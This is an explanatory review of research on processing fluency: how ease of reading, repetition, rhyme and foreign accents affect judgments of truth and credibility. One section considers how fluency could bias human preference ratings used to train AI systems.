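# How ease of processing affects judgments of human experts and AI answers

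## What processing fluency is and how it enters a judgment

Processing fluency is the ease with which a person perceives, understands or recalls something. Its opposite is disfluency. Black type on white paper is easier to read than yellow type, and a speaker is easier to understand in a quiet room than on a bad phone line. Systematic research on fluency began in the psychology of memory, where experimenters noticed that people mistook ease of processing for familiarity, and even for fame (Winkielman, Jasko and Yoo, *Fluency shapes evaluations*, 2025). Later experiments linked fluency to judgments of truth, risk and value.

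In a typical case, the psychologists Newman and Schwarz, in *Good Sound, Good Research*, played people the same conference talks with clear or degraded audio. Each of the 97 viewers saw one talk of each kind. When the sound was bad, they thought the speaker less intelligent and the research less important, as Gersema reported in *The quality of audio influences whether you believe what you hear* (2018), even though the sound had no bearing on the research itself.

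Does ease of processing change how much people believe experts? And does it change how people rate answers from AI systems? Developers use such ratings to train these systems.

### The kinds of fluency

*Processing Fluency as the Source of Experiences at the Fringe of Consciousness* (Reber, Fazendeiro and Winkielman, 2002) sorts fluency by the mental work involved. Perceptual fluency is the ease of making out what is physically there, and it rises with contrast, clarity, repetition and longer exposure. Conceptual fluency is the ease of working out what something means. Retrieval fluency is the ease of recalling something. Linguistic fluency, the ease of pronouncing a word or following a sentence, draws on both perception and meaning, and is the kind most obviously involved when someone reads AI-written text.

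Reber and colleagues also separate objective fluency, the actual speed and accuracy of processing, from subjective fluency, the feeling of ease. The two usually go together, though they suggest that alcohol may make people feel much quicker than they are. People can also recognise a familiar face quickly without noticing any ease, and Winkielman and colleagues argue that such unfelt fluency can still influence an evaluation, for instance by making a face look slightly happier.

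The word "fluency" covers such different things mainly because they seem to end in the same feeling. Reber and colleagues describe an experiment in which the contrast between a shape and its background affected how fast people detected the shape, while its symmetry affected how fast they told it from another shape. These look like separate stages of perception, yet both contrast and symmetry affected people's reports of how easy the shape was to see. The feeling combines different sources of ease, and people can't tell from the feeling alone which source produced it.

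Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*, found that the size of a fluency effect depends on whether the source of the fluency matches the dimension people are judging. So a result about how fonts affect judgments of prettiness does not necessarily apply to how sentence structure affects judgments of truth.

### From a feeling of ease to a verdict

The standard explanation of how ease gets into a judgment is feelings-as-information theory, which grew out of research on mood. Schwarz (2010), in *Feelings-as-Information Theory*, traces it to an experiment from 1983. Schwarz and Gerald Clore had participants describe a happy or a sad event in vivid detail, in an odd little room once used for hearing research with monkeys, and then asked how satisfied they were with their lives. Sad participants reported less satisfaction. But when the experimenters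 had suggested that the room itself might make people feel low, the sad participants discounted their mood, and their answers matched those of people whose mood nobody had touched. They had the same feeling and the same sad memory fresh in mind. What differed was where they thought the feeling came from. (Happy moods did not respond to the suggestion, which puzzled the researchers. Schwarz later proposed that sadness makes people more analytical, an explanation that came after the data.)

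Applied to fluency, the account has four steps. First, a person encounters a stimulus that is easy or hard to process, either because of its own features or because of what the person has encountered before. Second, the person feels this ease or difficulty, usually at the edge of awareness. Easy processing feels mildly pleasant. In studies that Reber and colleagues review, electrodes over the smiling muscle recorded more activity when experimenters made pictures easier to process.

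Judgments go wrong when people treat a feeling of ease or difficulty as information about the content they are judging, although the feeling came from something else. Psychologists call this misattribution. It needs no conscious reasoning, because people assume by default that what they feel is about what they are attending to. Schwarz (2018), in *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, observes that people are very sensitive to ease and difficulty but insensitive to the source. For example, they expect an exercise routine to be demanding when its instructions are in a font that is hard to read. The Yale psychologist Brian Scholl told Michigan Public (2025) about a video meeting in which one colleague had a tinny laptop microphone and another had studio-quality sound. He said the second colleague's contributions "just seemed somehow more profound."

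Misattribution can be tested, since people should stop using the feeling once they notice its true source. In a study that Reber and colleagues summarise, Winkielman and Fazendeiro showed people pictures, each after a related or unrelated word. A related word made the picture easier to process, and people liked it more. This preference disappeared in another group, who were told that music playing in the background might influence their reactions. The music wasn't the true source of the feeling, but it gave people something else to attribute it to. However, Schwarz notes that people who suspect a bias and have little other information tend to overcorrect and end up biased the other way.

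In the last step, a person turns the feeling into a judgment by applying a rule about what ease means. Psychologists call such a rule a lay theory. "Easy means true" is one, and it has some basis, because claims that are familiar, coherent and consistent with what people already know really are easier to process. Other rules lead to different judgments. Winkielman and colleagues describe an experiment in which people recalled either four childhood events, which is easy, or twelve, which is hard. Participants whom the experimenters had told that trouble remembering means nothing bad happened judged their childhoods happier after the hard task than after the easy one. Those who had been told the opposite judged their childhoods less happy after the hard task. Consumers sometimes value a product less when its advertisement is easy to read, presumably because they take ease as a sign that the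 product is common.

Ease does not raise every judgment, and it affects some people more than others. According to Schwarz, people rely less on their feelings when they have expertise or other relevant information, and more when they are under time pressure. Feelings also have more influence when they change. Schwarz reports that effects are larger in experiments where each person sees both easy and hard items than in those where each person sees only one kind. This matters for AI answers because raters often see two side by side. If the pattern holds there, fluency should influence a paired comparison more than a rating of a single answer.

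### Fluency as a hidden variable

A simple model makes the problem precise:

rating = a × quality + b × fluency + noise

Here *a* is the weight a rater gives to how good the answer is, *b* is the weight they give to how easy it is to process, and the noise covers everything that varies from one rating to the next. Fluency is a hidden variable because the rater reports only the total, so nobody can tell from a score of 9 how much of it is due to the answer being right.

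Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.5, so raters care twice as much about quality as about ease, and two answers compare as follows (the numbers are invented).

| | Quality | Fluency | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 7 | 4 | 7 + 2 = 9 |
| Answer B | 6 | 8 | 6 + 4 = 10 |

Answer A is better but loses. A better answer loses on average whenever b times its deficit in fluency exceeds a times its lead in quality. Here the deficit is 4 and the lead is 1, so any b above 0.25 is enough. Collecting more ratings does not help, because it averages out the noise but not the effect of fluency.

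The model also explains why experimenters degrade a recording. Because both versions contain the same talk, quality is constant, and the gap between the ratings estimates b times the difference in fluency. Ordinary ratings lack this control. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that when two features of a text always occur together, no analysis can separate their effects. If every accurate answer in a collection is also well laid out, we can't tell from the ratings whether raters were rewarding accuracy or layout.

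A confounder is a common cause of two things, which can make them correlate even if neither affects the other. For example, scientists who understand a subject deeply may explain it more clearly and also be right more often. Listeners who know the scientists' records will then give clear speakers higher ratings, even if clarity itself has no effect. To find the effect of clarity, a researcher should adjust for the scientists' understanding. A mediator is a step between a cause and its effect. A bad microphone, for example, makes a talk hard to follow, and that difficulty lowers the rating. To find the microphone's total effect, a researcher should not adjust for the difficulty, because doing so would remove the effect being measured.

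Fluency is hard to correct for because it can either confound the effect of quality on a judgment or carry part of that effect. A coherent argument is easier to follow *because* it is coherent, so subtracting everything that fluency contributes would strip a good answer of credit it deserves. The rater can also be a source of confounding. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts who ask an AI system about niche topics, receive answers dense with jargon, and prefer such answers. Their expertise affects both the text and the verdict. It presumably affects fluency as well, since doctors can easily read jargon that laypeople struggle to follow.

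### How ratings of AI answers become training

Developers collect much of their evidence about AI answers by showing a person a prompt and two answers and asking which answer is better. Many such choices make up preference data. The usual statistical model of these choices, described by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that the person privately assigns each answer a reward r, and that the probability of choosing A over B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts any difference into a number between 0 and 1. If the rewards are equal, the probability is one half; if A's reward is one point higher, it is about 73 percent. Developers then train a separate reward model to assign scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The trained reward model can score answers that no person has rated. In the last stage, reinforcement learning,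 the AI system produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the system to produce more answers that score highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

If the expected ratings in the table serve as the rewards for the two invented answers, people choose B over A about 73 percent of the time under this procedure. If they judged on quality alone, they would choose A about 73 percent of the time. A majority vote among eleven independent raters makes the problem worse, picking B about 95 percent of the time. A reward model that fits the individual choices perfectly will score B one point above A. This is not a statistical error, because people did choose B more often. Two points of fluency then earn as much reward as one point of quality, and training will favour whichever is easier to produce.

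How much this happens with real raters and models is an empirical question. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that the scores of some reward models correlate with the recognisable styles of particular AI models, though only weakly on average. This suggests that something other than quality affects the scores, but a recognisable style is not necessarily easy to process, so the finding does not show that fluency affects them.

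### Length, polish, confidence and accent

Features of presentation can affect judgments for reasons other than fluency. Length is the clearest example. A long answer usually takes more work to read than a short one, so a rater who prefers it may be rewarding apparent thoroughness despite the effort. Headings and tidy lists can make a text easier to scan, but they can also suggest that the writer took care. Audiences treat a confident tone, rightly or wrongly, as a sign of how much the speaker knows. A foreign accent can make speech harder to process, but it can also reveal where the speaker comes from, so a prejudiced listener may believe the speaker less even when the words are easy to understand.

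According to Schwarz, if a feature changes a judgment through the feeling it produces, the feeling is serving as information. If it changes the judgment by some other route, the feature itself is better described as the information, as a job title or publication record would be. A study that finds higher ratings for longer or more confident answers has therefore found an effect of length or confidence. To show an effect of fluency, it would also have to show that the feature made the answer easier to process and that this ease accounts for the change in ratings.

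## How ease of processing becomes a judgment of truth

Testing whether ease itself makes people believe a statement requires making the statement easier to process without changing anything else about it. Varying the colour of the text comes close to this. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 students 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B", such as "Osorno is in Chile", and asked whether each one was true. Half the statements were about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some appeared in blue or red, which stand out against the white screen, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to read. The students judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier ones more often than that.

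The students had not seen these statements earlier in the experiment, so they could not have been remembering them from there. But the effect was small (d = 0.13). If scores follow a bell curve, the average easy-to-read statement would score higher than about 55 percent of the hard-to-read ones, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect.

Later attempts to find the colour effect have had mixed results. In *Judging the Truth-Value of a Statement*, Garcia-Marques, Silva and Mello (2016) gave 62 students forty new statements, half in strong colours and half in pale ones. The average truth rating was 4.22 out of 7 for both. Students took about half a second longer to respond to the pale statements, so the colours did affect ease. The researchers also told some students to judge carefully and others to go with their first impression, and made some students in both conditions hold a string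 of letters and numbers in mind. Students who judged carefully with nothing to memorise rated the easy-to-read statements as less true, while the rest showed the usual effect. The researchers suggest that the careful students suspected the colours of influencing them and overcorrected. That is plausible, but each of the four groups had only about fifteen people.

In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) found no effect of colour contrast on judgments of truth in two online studies, although people again read the high-contrast statements faster. After a meta-analysis of their own and published results, they concluded that the effect may be less robust than psychologists had thought. A related finding is that people believe concretely worded statements more than abstract ones, but Henderson tried to replicate it in two experiments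 for a thesis and found no effect large enough to be of interest.

### Repetition

Repetition has a larger and much better documented effect. People tend to believe a statement more if they have come across it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) describes a classic 1977 experiment by Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino. Participants heard forty statements, some true ("Lithium is the lightest of all metals") and some false (that the People's Republic of China was founded in 1947), and rated how likely each was to be true. In a later session they heard twenty of these again, along with twenty new ones, and gave the repeated statements higher ratings.

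Researchers can measure the effect by comparing repeated statements with new ones, or by comparing a statement's second rating with its first, as Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010) explain in *The truth about the truth*. Their meta-analysis found an effect of d = 0.49 for the comparison with new statements. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, later combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Small studies are more likely to be published if they find large effects, and after correcting for this they estimated an effect of 0.37 (95 percent confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44), on a scale almost identical to d. This is smaller than the earlier estimate but clearly above zero. The size of the effect varied a great deal between studies and depended partly on what the experimenters had asked people to do when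 they first encountered the statements.

Some experiments produce much larger effects. Garcia-Marques and colleagues used repetition instead of colour, and their 113 students judged 78 percent of repeated statements true, against 44 percent of new ones. Careful judgment reduced this difference only a little. Students who judged carefully and had nothing to memorise still accepted 71 percent of repeated statements and 46 percent of new ones.

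Warning people at the start that some statements are false does not fully protect them from believing those statements later, either. In an experiment that Reber and Unkelbach summarise, Begg and colleagues told participants that every statement from a man was true and every statement from a woman was false, or the other way round. Later, participants were more likely to believe statements from the "false" source than new statements. They had apparently forgotten who said what, but the statements had become easier to process.

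Reber and Unkelbach point out that repetition raises belief even in statements that people do not recognise. People do sometimes remember hearing a claim before and take this as a sign that it is true, but that cannot fully explain the effect of repetition, and ease of processing may also contribute.

*Assessing the truth effect's reliability and test–retest stability* (Calio, Nadarevic and Musch, 2025) outlines a more serious rival, the referential theory of Unkelbach and Rom. According to this theory, a statement brings up related items in memory, and people believe the statement if these items are numerous and fit together. Repetition strengthens the links between the items, which makes the statement both easier to process and more believable, but the ease does not have to cause the belief.

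Unkelbach and Rom tested this with pairs of contradictory statements, in a study that Vogel and colleagues discuss. After reading "Othello was the last opera of Verdi", people processed the similar statement "Falstaff was the last opera of Verdi" more quickly but believed it less. If ease produced belief, they should have believed it more. Vogel and colleagues reply that reaction times reflect both the ease of seeing the words and the ease of fitting their meaning into what one already knows, and that only the second should affect judgments of truth. This reply saves the fluency account, but if conceptual fluency is just the ease of fitting a statement into memory, the two theories become hard to tell apart because they predict nearly the same things.

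Repetition may also work in several ways at once. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* uses a diffusion model, which treats a decision as a gradual build-up of evidence towards one of two answers. It can separate how fast the evidence builds up from how far a person leans towards one answer at the start. Repetition shortened reading times and made people lean towards "true". It also seemed to speed up the build-up of evidence, but only when the analysis included reading time.

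The effect is robust on average but hard to measure in any one person. Calio and colleagues tested 166 people twice, about a week apart, and found that the size of a person's effect in the first session barely predicted its size in the second. They attributed this mainly to unreliable measures, so people may still differ in how much repetition sways them. But researchers cannot yet use the standard tests to identify people who are easily swayed.

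### Rhyme

Replacing a rhyming word with a synonym can remove the rhyme while keeping most of a statement's meaning. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000), in *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)*, asked people how accurately various aphorisms describe human behaviour. According to The American Scholar's *If It Talks Like the Truth*, they collected thirty rhyming aphorisms that neither they nor the participants knew, and made a non-rhyming version of each by replacing its last word with a synonym. For example, "Caution and measure will win you treasure" became "Caution and measure will win you riches". People judged the rhyming versions more accurate, but the difference shrank when the researchers cautioned them to separate an aphorism's poetic qualities from its content.

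McGlone and Tofighbakhsh also tested whether people simply prefer the original wording because a substituted word tends to sound clumsy. They changed aphorisms that had never rhymed, such as "Fools live poor to die rich", which became "Fools live poor to die wealthy". These changes made no difference to the ratings.

Tonković and Marković (2025), in *Bez alata nema posla. Efekt rime u izrekama*, repeated the experiment in Croatian with 153 people aged 18 to 25 and fifty little-known sayings. The average ratings on a seven-point scale were as follows.

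| | Original | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Rhyming sayings, ordinary instructions | 5.28 | 5.04 |
| Non-rhyming sayings, ordinary instructions | 4.96 | 4.96 |
| Rhyming sayings, told to ignore style | 5.19 | 5.10 |
| Non-rhyming sayings, told to ignore style | 4.93 | 4.93 |

Under ordinary instructions, participants rated sayings about a quarter of a point lower without the rhyme. Divided by the spread of the ratings, that is a d of roughly 0.3. Tonković and Marković report that, unlike in the original study, telling participants to ignore style did not remove the effect. Their averages are less clear, because the gap fell from 0.24 to 0.09 and the statistical test did not establish whether this drop was real or due to chance. A larger study might well find that the instruction helps.

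The experiments show that rhyme can raise belief, but they also leave uncertain whether it does so by making sentences easier to process. In an earlier study, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999) found that people judged rhyming versions more accurate even though the non-rhyming versions were equally easy to understand. Rhyme might make the sound of a sentence easier to process without making its meaning easier to understand. But people might also find rhymes pleasing and be more willing to believe what pleases them. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh called this second explanation the Keats heuristic, after the poet's line that beauty is truth.

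### Ease of reading and ease of meaning

Comparing the effects of repetition and colour across experiments is risky, because one experiment may have varied repetition more strongly than another varied colour. Vogel and colleagues avoided this problem by varying repetition and colour in the same experiment. They first showed people 28 trivia statements, then 56 more, half of them new and half paraphrases of the earlier ones. They printed half of each kind in high contrast and half in low contrast. Paraphrases repeat a sentence's meaning but not its look. For example, people who had read that the second of Gulliver's travels led to Brobdingnag might later read that Brobdingnag was the second place he went to in his journeys.

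In the first experiment, 132 people rated how true the statements were and another 132 rated how pretty they looked. In the second, 102 people saw each statement for five seconds before learning which of the two judgments to make, which stopped them from ignoring the meaning when they only had to judge the look. The table shows how much each kind of ease changed the ratings on a six-point scale.

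| | Repeated rather than new content | High rather than low contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Truth, experiment 1 | +0.43 | +0.10 |
| Truth, experiment 2 | +0.82 | +0.24 |
| Beauty, experiment 1 | no reliable effect | +1.00 |
| Beauty, experiment 2 | +0.16 | +1.28 |

Repetition affected truth ratings much more than contrast did, while the reverse was true for beauty ratings. The same colours changed beauty ratings by a point or more, so the weak effect of contrast on truth was not due to too small a difference in colour. The beauty result is less informative about fluency, because people may like the look of strong contrast whether or not it makes reading easier.

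Contrast affected judgments of truth in both experiments, unlike in the studies by Aktepe and Heck. Overall, the evidence suggests that ease of reading has a small, unreliable effect on belief, while familiar content has a moderate, reliable effect. Vogel and colleagues add that contrast may matter more when people have no better basis for judgment. In most of the older experiments on colour, only ease of reading varied, and not other kinds of ease.

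### Ease compared with what came before

People may respond less to how easy something is to process than to whether it is easier than they expected, an idea known as relative fluency. Reber and Unkelbach describe an experiment in which Whittlesea and Williams showed people real words, made-up words that are easy to read, such as HENSION, and made-up words that are hard to read, such as STOFWUS. Later, people had to say which items they had already seen. They processed real words most easily, but the new items they most often mistook for ones they had seen were words like HENSION. People expect real words to be easy to read, but when a made-up word is easy, they seem to explain the ease by concluding that they have seen the word before.

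Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke applied the idea to judgments of truth in 2008. They showed people a run of statements in similar colours, followed by one that was about as easy to read, noticeably easier or noticeably harder. High contrast made a statement more believable only when the statements before it had lower contrast. Aktepe and Heck tried to replicate this result, varying the length of the runs and adding a step to calibrate colours on people's screens. They found no effect of a sudden change in contrast.

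The evidence from repetition is stronger. In a 2009 experiment, Dechêne and colleagues found that repeated statements gained credibility when mixed with new ones, but not when every statement on the list was a repeat. Their 2010 meta-analysis fits this result. The gap in ratings between repeated and new statements was larger than the rise in a statement's own rating from its first presentation to its second. This suggests that new statements lose some credibility when they appear beside familiar ones.

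As noted earlier, fluency effects tend to be larger when each person sees both easy and hard items, as people do when they compare two AI answers side by side. Relative fluency could explain this, because people can then judge how easy each item is to process against the other. But the colour result failed to replicate, so we can't assume that a difference in appearance alone would sway such a comparison.

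### Teaching people that easy means false

The link between ease and truth could be innate or learned. Reber and Unkelbach describe a 2007 study in which Unkelbach tested this by teaching some participants the opposite link. During training, participants saw statements that were obviously true, such as "A day has 24 h", or obviously false, such as "Aluminum is heavier than gold". For one group, all the true statements were easy to read and all the false ones were hard to read. For another group, this was reversed. Everyone then judged statements whose truth few people would know, such as one about whether cactuses can reproduce without fertilisation. The first group was more likely to believe the statements that were easy to read, and the second group the ones that were hard to read.

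This supports the lay-theory account, because the same feeling led people to opposite judgments depending on the rule they had learned. It also suggests that the usual rule comes from experience. Unkelbach argues that people usually take ease as a sign of truth because they have tended to find the two together. In *When Fluency Signals Truth*, Scholl, Greifeneder and Bless (2014) see no conflict between lay theories and this kind of learning, since people may learn their lay theories from feedback.

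In a further experiment, Unkelbach trained people with colours and then tested them with repeated and new statements, all in the same format. They now judged repeated statements *less* likely to be true than new ones. That is hard to explain if they had learned only that dark print means false, and nothing about ease.

But people do not always extend the new rule to other kinds of ease. When Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015) varied colour and repetition together in the test, people applied the reversed rule to colour but still treated repetition as a sign of truth. The reversal was also harder to produce when the training used repetition. So people do not seem to have a single rule for all kinds of ease. Their trust in familiar content is harder to reverse than their trust in clear print, perhaps because they have had better reasons for it.

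The effect may also be limited to the setting in which people learned it. Reber and Unkelbach compare it to reading a murder mystery. Experienced readers know that the obvious suspect is never the murderer, but they don't conclude that obvious explanations are wrong elsewhere.

People can also learn whether to rely on ease. Scholl and colleagues gave 88 students 56 obscure statements and told them after each answer whether they had been right. The researchers rigged this feedback so that trusting the easy-to-read statements was always correct for some students and no better than guessing for others. Over five experiments of this sort, people relied more on ease when doing so had worked before. However, they learned this from feedback on their answers, which someone reading the news or listening to an expert rarely gets.

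### When ease is good evidence

Trusting ease is a mistake in most of these experiments, but only because the researchers repeated true and false statements equally often, so ease did not help distinguish them. Elsewhere, true statements might feel easy more often than false ones. Cue validity is how well a cue, such as fluency, separates true statements from false ones in a given environment.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a feeling of ease should change someone's mind:

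P(true | easy) / P(false | easy) = [P(true) / P(false)] × [P(easy | true) / P(easy | false)]

The left side is the odds that a statement is true, given that it felt easy to process. The first fraction on the right is the odds beforehand, and the second is how many times more often true statements feel easy than false ones do. Suppose the odds start even, and 70 percent of true statements and 40 percent of false ones feel easy. The second fraction is then 0.70 / 0.40 = 1.75, so the odds become 1.75 to 1, a probability of 1.75 / 2.75, or about 64 percent.

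A writer might instead be about equally smooth when right and when wrong, so that 98 percent of the true statements and 97 percent of the false ones feel easy. The fraction is then 0.98 / 0.97, or about 1.01, and the probability stays at about 50 percent. All the figures in the following table are illustrative, not taken from any study. The last column shows how often people would be right if they believed everything that felt easy and rejected everything else.

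| | True statements that feel easy | False statements that feel easy | Chance that an easy statement is true | Judgments that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease goes with truth | 70% | 40% | 64% | 65% |
| Writer equally smooth when right and wrong | 98% | 97% | 50% | 50.5% |
| Campaign that polishes its falsehoods | 60% | 80% | 43% | 40% |

How well ease indicates truth depends on how much easier true statements feel than false ones, not on how easy the text is overall. The smooth writer's text is the easiest of the three to read, but its ease gives the reader almost no help in judging what is true. A statement that felt hard would still be informative, since it would have only a 40 percent chance of being true, but only about one statement in forty would feel hard.

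Reber and Unkelbach use Bayes' rule to defend people who trust ease. They adopt the philosopher Alvin Goldman's standard that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that produces true beliefs more often than chance. They assume that repetition makes true and false statements equally easy. The second fraction in the formula then becomes 1, and the chance that an easy statement is true equals the share of true statements among those the person has encountered. If most of what people hear is true, most of what feels easy to them is also true.

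In this argument, ease marks a statement as one people have probably heard before, and such a statement is likely to be true because a high share of the statements people hear are true. Ease does not help them separate the true statements they have heard from the false ones. The argument therefore depends heavily on which statements one counts. A reviewer of the paper calculated the result for all possible statements, of which perhaps one in a thousand is true. If a third of the true ones and one in a thousand of the false ones felt easy, an easy statement would have about a 25 percent chance of being true. Ease would have raised its probability 250-fold, but it would still probably be false. Reber and Unkelbach reply that a person only needs to judge the statements they come across.

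Even if most repeated statements are true, people may gain little from relying on ease of processing, because they follow it only some of the time. In a study by Unkelbach and Stahl, students judged about 59 percent of repeated statements true. Reber and Unkelbach round this to 60 percent and suppose that 90 out of every 100 repeated statements are true. People who accept 60 percent of the statements, regardless of which are true, would accept 54 true ones and reject 4 false ones. They would be right about 58 of the 100, while someone who believed every statement would be right about 90.

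Reber and Unkelbach argue that most of what people hear is true, though they admit that nobody has measured this directly. A question such as how tall the Great Pyramid is has one right answer and countless wrong ones, so the right answer should come up more often than any particular wrong one. True statements are also consistent with each other, and people find coherent material easier to process. Speakers also mostly say what they believe. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* supports part of this defence with a formal model in which believing repeated statements more makes people more accurate if the source usually tells the truth but sometimes makes mistakes.

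These reasons are weaker where someone benefits from repeating a falsehood. Reber and Unkelbach name advertising and political campaigns as exceptions. They also note that authoritarian governments suppress true statements, which then feel unfamiliar when people later hear them. Knowing which sources to distrust is only a partial defence, because people may forget where they heard a claim before they forget the claim.

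## Whether a foreign accent makes a statement less believable

A foreign accent may make a speaker less credible, either because listeners are prejudiced or because the accent makes speech harder to process. If listeners wrongly attribute that difficulty to the statement, they will believe accented speakers less even if they have nothing against foreigners.

Lev-Ari and Keysar (2010), in *Why don't we believe non-native speakers?*, tried to isolate the effect of processing difficulty. Their speakers only recited statements that the experimenter had supplied, so listeners had no reason to wonder what the speakers knew. To make this clear, the researchers first had each listener do the same job, recording five statements, supposedly for future participants, and learning only afterwards which were true. The listeners then heard 45 statements, such as "A giraffe can go without water longer than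 a camel can", from three native English speakers, three people with a mild foreign accent and three with a heavy one. They marked each statement on a 14-centimetre line from "definitely false" to "definitely true".

Thirty people took part, and the researchers dropped two who had guessed the purpose. In a second experiment, they told 27 new listeners that the study was about whether the difficulty of understanding speakers affects how much people believe them. These listeners also rated how hard each speaker was to understand. The table shows the average distance from the "false" end of the line, in centimetres.

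| | Native accent | Mild accent | Heavy accent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, no warning | 7.59 | 6.95 | 6.84 |
| Experiment 2, warned | 7.47 | 7.52 | 6.90 |

Listeners who got no warning placed accented statements closer to "false" than native speakers' statements, by about 5 percent of the line's length. Warned listeners rated mildly accented statements much like native ones but rated heavily accented statements as less true. They also believed statements less when they found the speaker harder to understand, as the fluency account predicts. Lev-Ari and Keysar caution that the two experiments are not directly comparable, because only the second grouped the statements by speaker.

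The first experiment also produced a result that fits the fluency account poorly. Heavy accents are harder to follow than mild ones, so they should have reduced credibility more, but the difference was negligible. Lev-Ari and Keysar suggest that listeners may have noticed the heavy accents and partly corrected for them. The second experiment gives this explanation some support because it shows that listeners can correct for an accent, but they did so only for the mild ones.

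The samples were small, but the number of speakers is a bigger worry. The statistical analysis allowed for differences between listeners and between statements, but not between speakers. With only three voices at each accent level, one native speaker who sounded unusually sure could have produced much of the gap. The speakers with mild and heavy accents also had mostly different native languages.

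Having speakers recite someone else's words does not completely rule out prejudice. It removes one reason for doubt, that the speaker may be ignorant, but a listener who dislikes a voice may still feel less inclined to agree with the statement. Listeners could not identify the speakers' native languages, so stereotypes about particular nations are an unlikely explanation, but a general distrust of foreigners could still have influenced their judgments.

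### Making the accent easier to follow

If people doubt accented speech because it is harder to process, then practice with an accent should make its speakers more believable. *Facilitating the processing of foreign accent reduces bias against nonnative speakers* (Grabka and Lev-Ari, 2021) tested this with 220 native speakers of British English. Half the participants listened to eight short stories told by British speakers, and half to stories told by Polish-accented speakers. All participants then rated 50 trivia statements, half in each accent, on a 100-point scale. Finally, they wrote down sentences spoken by the Polish-accented speakers, to test comprehension.

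Participants who had heard the British stories rated Polish-accented statements about 22 points lower than British-accented ones. The gap was about a third smaller among those who had heard the Polish-accented stories, who also did better on the comprehension test. In a mediation analysis, better comprehension accounted for 90 percent of this reduction.

The 90 percent refers only to the benefit of practice, so it supports the fluency account less strongly than it appears to. Even after practice, a gap of about 14 points remained, which the analysis does not explain. The comprehension test also favored one group. Its sentences came from the stories, and that group had already heard those exact recordings, while the other had heard the same sentences in British voices.

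In *The effects of exposure and explicit stereotypes on veracity judgments*, Barlow, Beardsley and colleagues (2024) repeated the study with the original recordings. They preregistered the study (published their plan in advance) and analysed responses from 216 people in England recruited online. The table compares their results with the averages they calculated from the original data.

| | Original | Replication |
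|---|---|---|
| **After British stories** | | |
| Truth rating, British accent | 60.5 | 53 to 55 |
| Truth rating, Polish accent | 38.2 | 53 to 55 |
| Words understood, out of 60 | 36.0 | 50.5 |
| **After Polish-accented stories** | | |
| Truth rating, British accent | 58.0 | 53 to 55 |
| Truth rating, Polish accent | 43.8 | 53 to 55 |
| Words understood, out of 60 | 51.7 | 50.1 |

Neither the accent nor the practice made any detectable difference to belief. Barlow and colleagues checked whether participants had used less of the scale, and whether slow participants or people who knew some Polish had hidden the effect. None of these explained the result. They also asked participants how far they agreed with common stereotypes about Polish migrants. People who agreed more gave lower truth ratings to all the statements, including the British-accented ones, so there was no sign of prejudice against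 the Polish-accented speakers in particular.

Barlow and colleagues still maintain that their result does not refute the fluency account. Their participants understood the Polish-accented speakers well even without practice, perhaps because they heard many accents in daily life. If the accent was easy for them to understand, the account predicts that it would not make statements less believable.

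This argument is sound, but it assumes that the accent was easy to understand. The comprehension test contained only Polish-accented sentences, so it cannot show that they were as easy as British-accented ones. It also counted correct words rather than measuring comprehensibility, which is how easy a listener says a speaker is to understand. A listener can get every word right and still find the speaker hard to understand. Grabka and Lev-Ari note that accented speech takes more processing even when people understand it fully. Barlow's listeners were not asked how hard they found the accent, but if they did have to work harder and believed the statements anyway, the result counts against the account.

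The replication is stronger evidence against an effect as large as the original. Relative to the scale, the 22-point gap was more than four times the one Lev-Ari and Keysar found in 2010. A study of over 200 people with the same recordings should have easily found even a fraction of it. The original participants came through personal contacts, mailing lists and social media, and many worked in the public sector. They may have differed from the online sample in some way that matters, but no one has shown how.

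### Other attempts to find the effect

Earlier, Souza and Markman (2013) tried to extend the 2010 finding in *Foreign accent does not influence cognitive judgments*. They reasoned that if people believe speech less when it is harder to understand, background noise should also lower belief, and noise does not indicate where a speaker comes from. They mixed a native speaker's statements with different levels of white noise for 26 students, and with the babble of other voices for two more groups of 12 and 13. Separate listeners confirmed that more noise generally made the statements harder to understand, but truth ratings hardly changed.

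They then had 65 students listen to native, Brazilian and Korean speakers of English, and again found that accent had no effect on truth ratings. They had not checked whether these accents were hard to follow, but they did check in a last experiment, which used spoken product reviews. On a seven-point scale of difficulty, listeners rated the accented reviews 3.54 on average and the native ones 1.05. Sixty other students heard the reviews and estimated what each product should cost. Good reviews raised their estimates and bad reviews lowered them, but the accent made no difference. Souza and Markman concluded that the 2010 result might have been a false positive.

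Their work is the most direct evidence against the fluency account, because they showed in the noise and review experiments that the difficulty was real. However, the noise groups were very small, and every statement they heard had some noise. Estimating a price is also different from judging whether a statement is true.

Two studies in Switzerland found no effect either. Ladina Stocker translated the original statements into French and German and had native speakers of each language rate them in several accents. According to Hanzlíková and Skarnitzl (2017), in *Credibility of native and non-native speakers of English revisited*, the accents did not affect the ratings. In a separate task, the same participants mostly linked words related to credibility with their own group's accent, so they had a stereotype about who is credible but did not apply it to the statements. Wetzel, Zufferey and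 Gygax (2021), in *Do non-native and unfamiliar accents sound less credible?*, tested familiar and unfamiliar accents, both native and foreign, and found that French speakers did not judge foreign-accented statements less truthful. Their paper appeared in a journal devoted to null results, which other journals have often been reluctant to publish.

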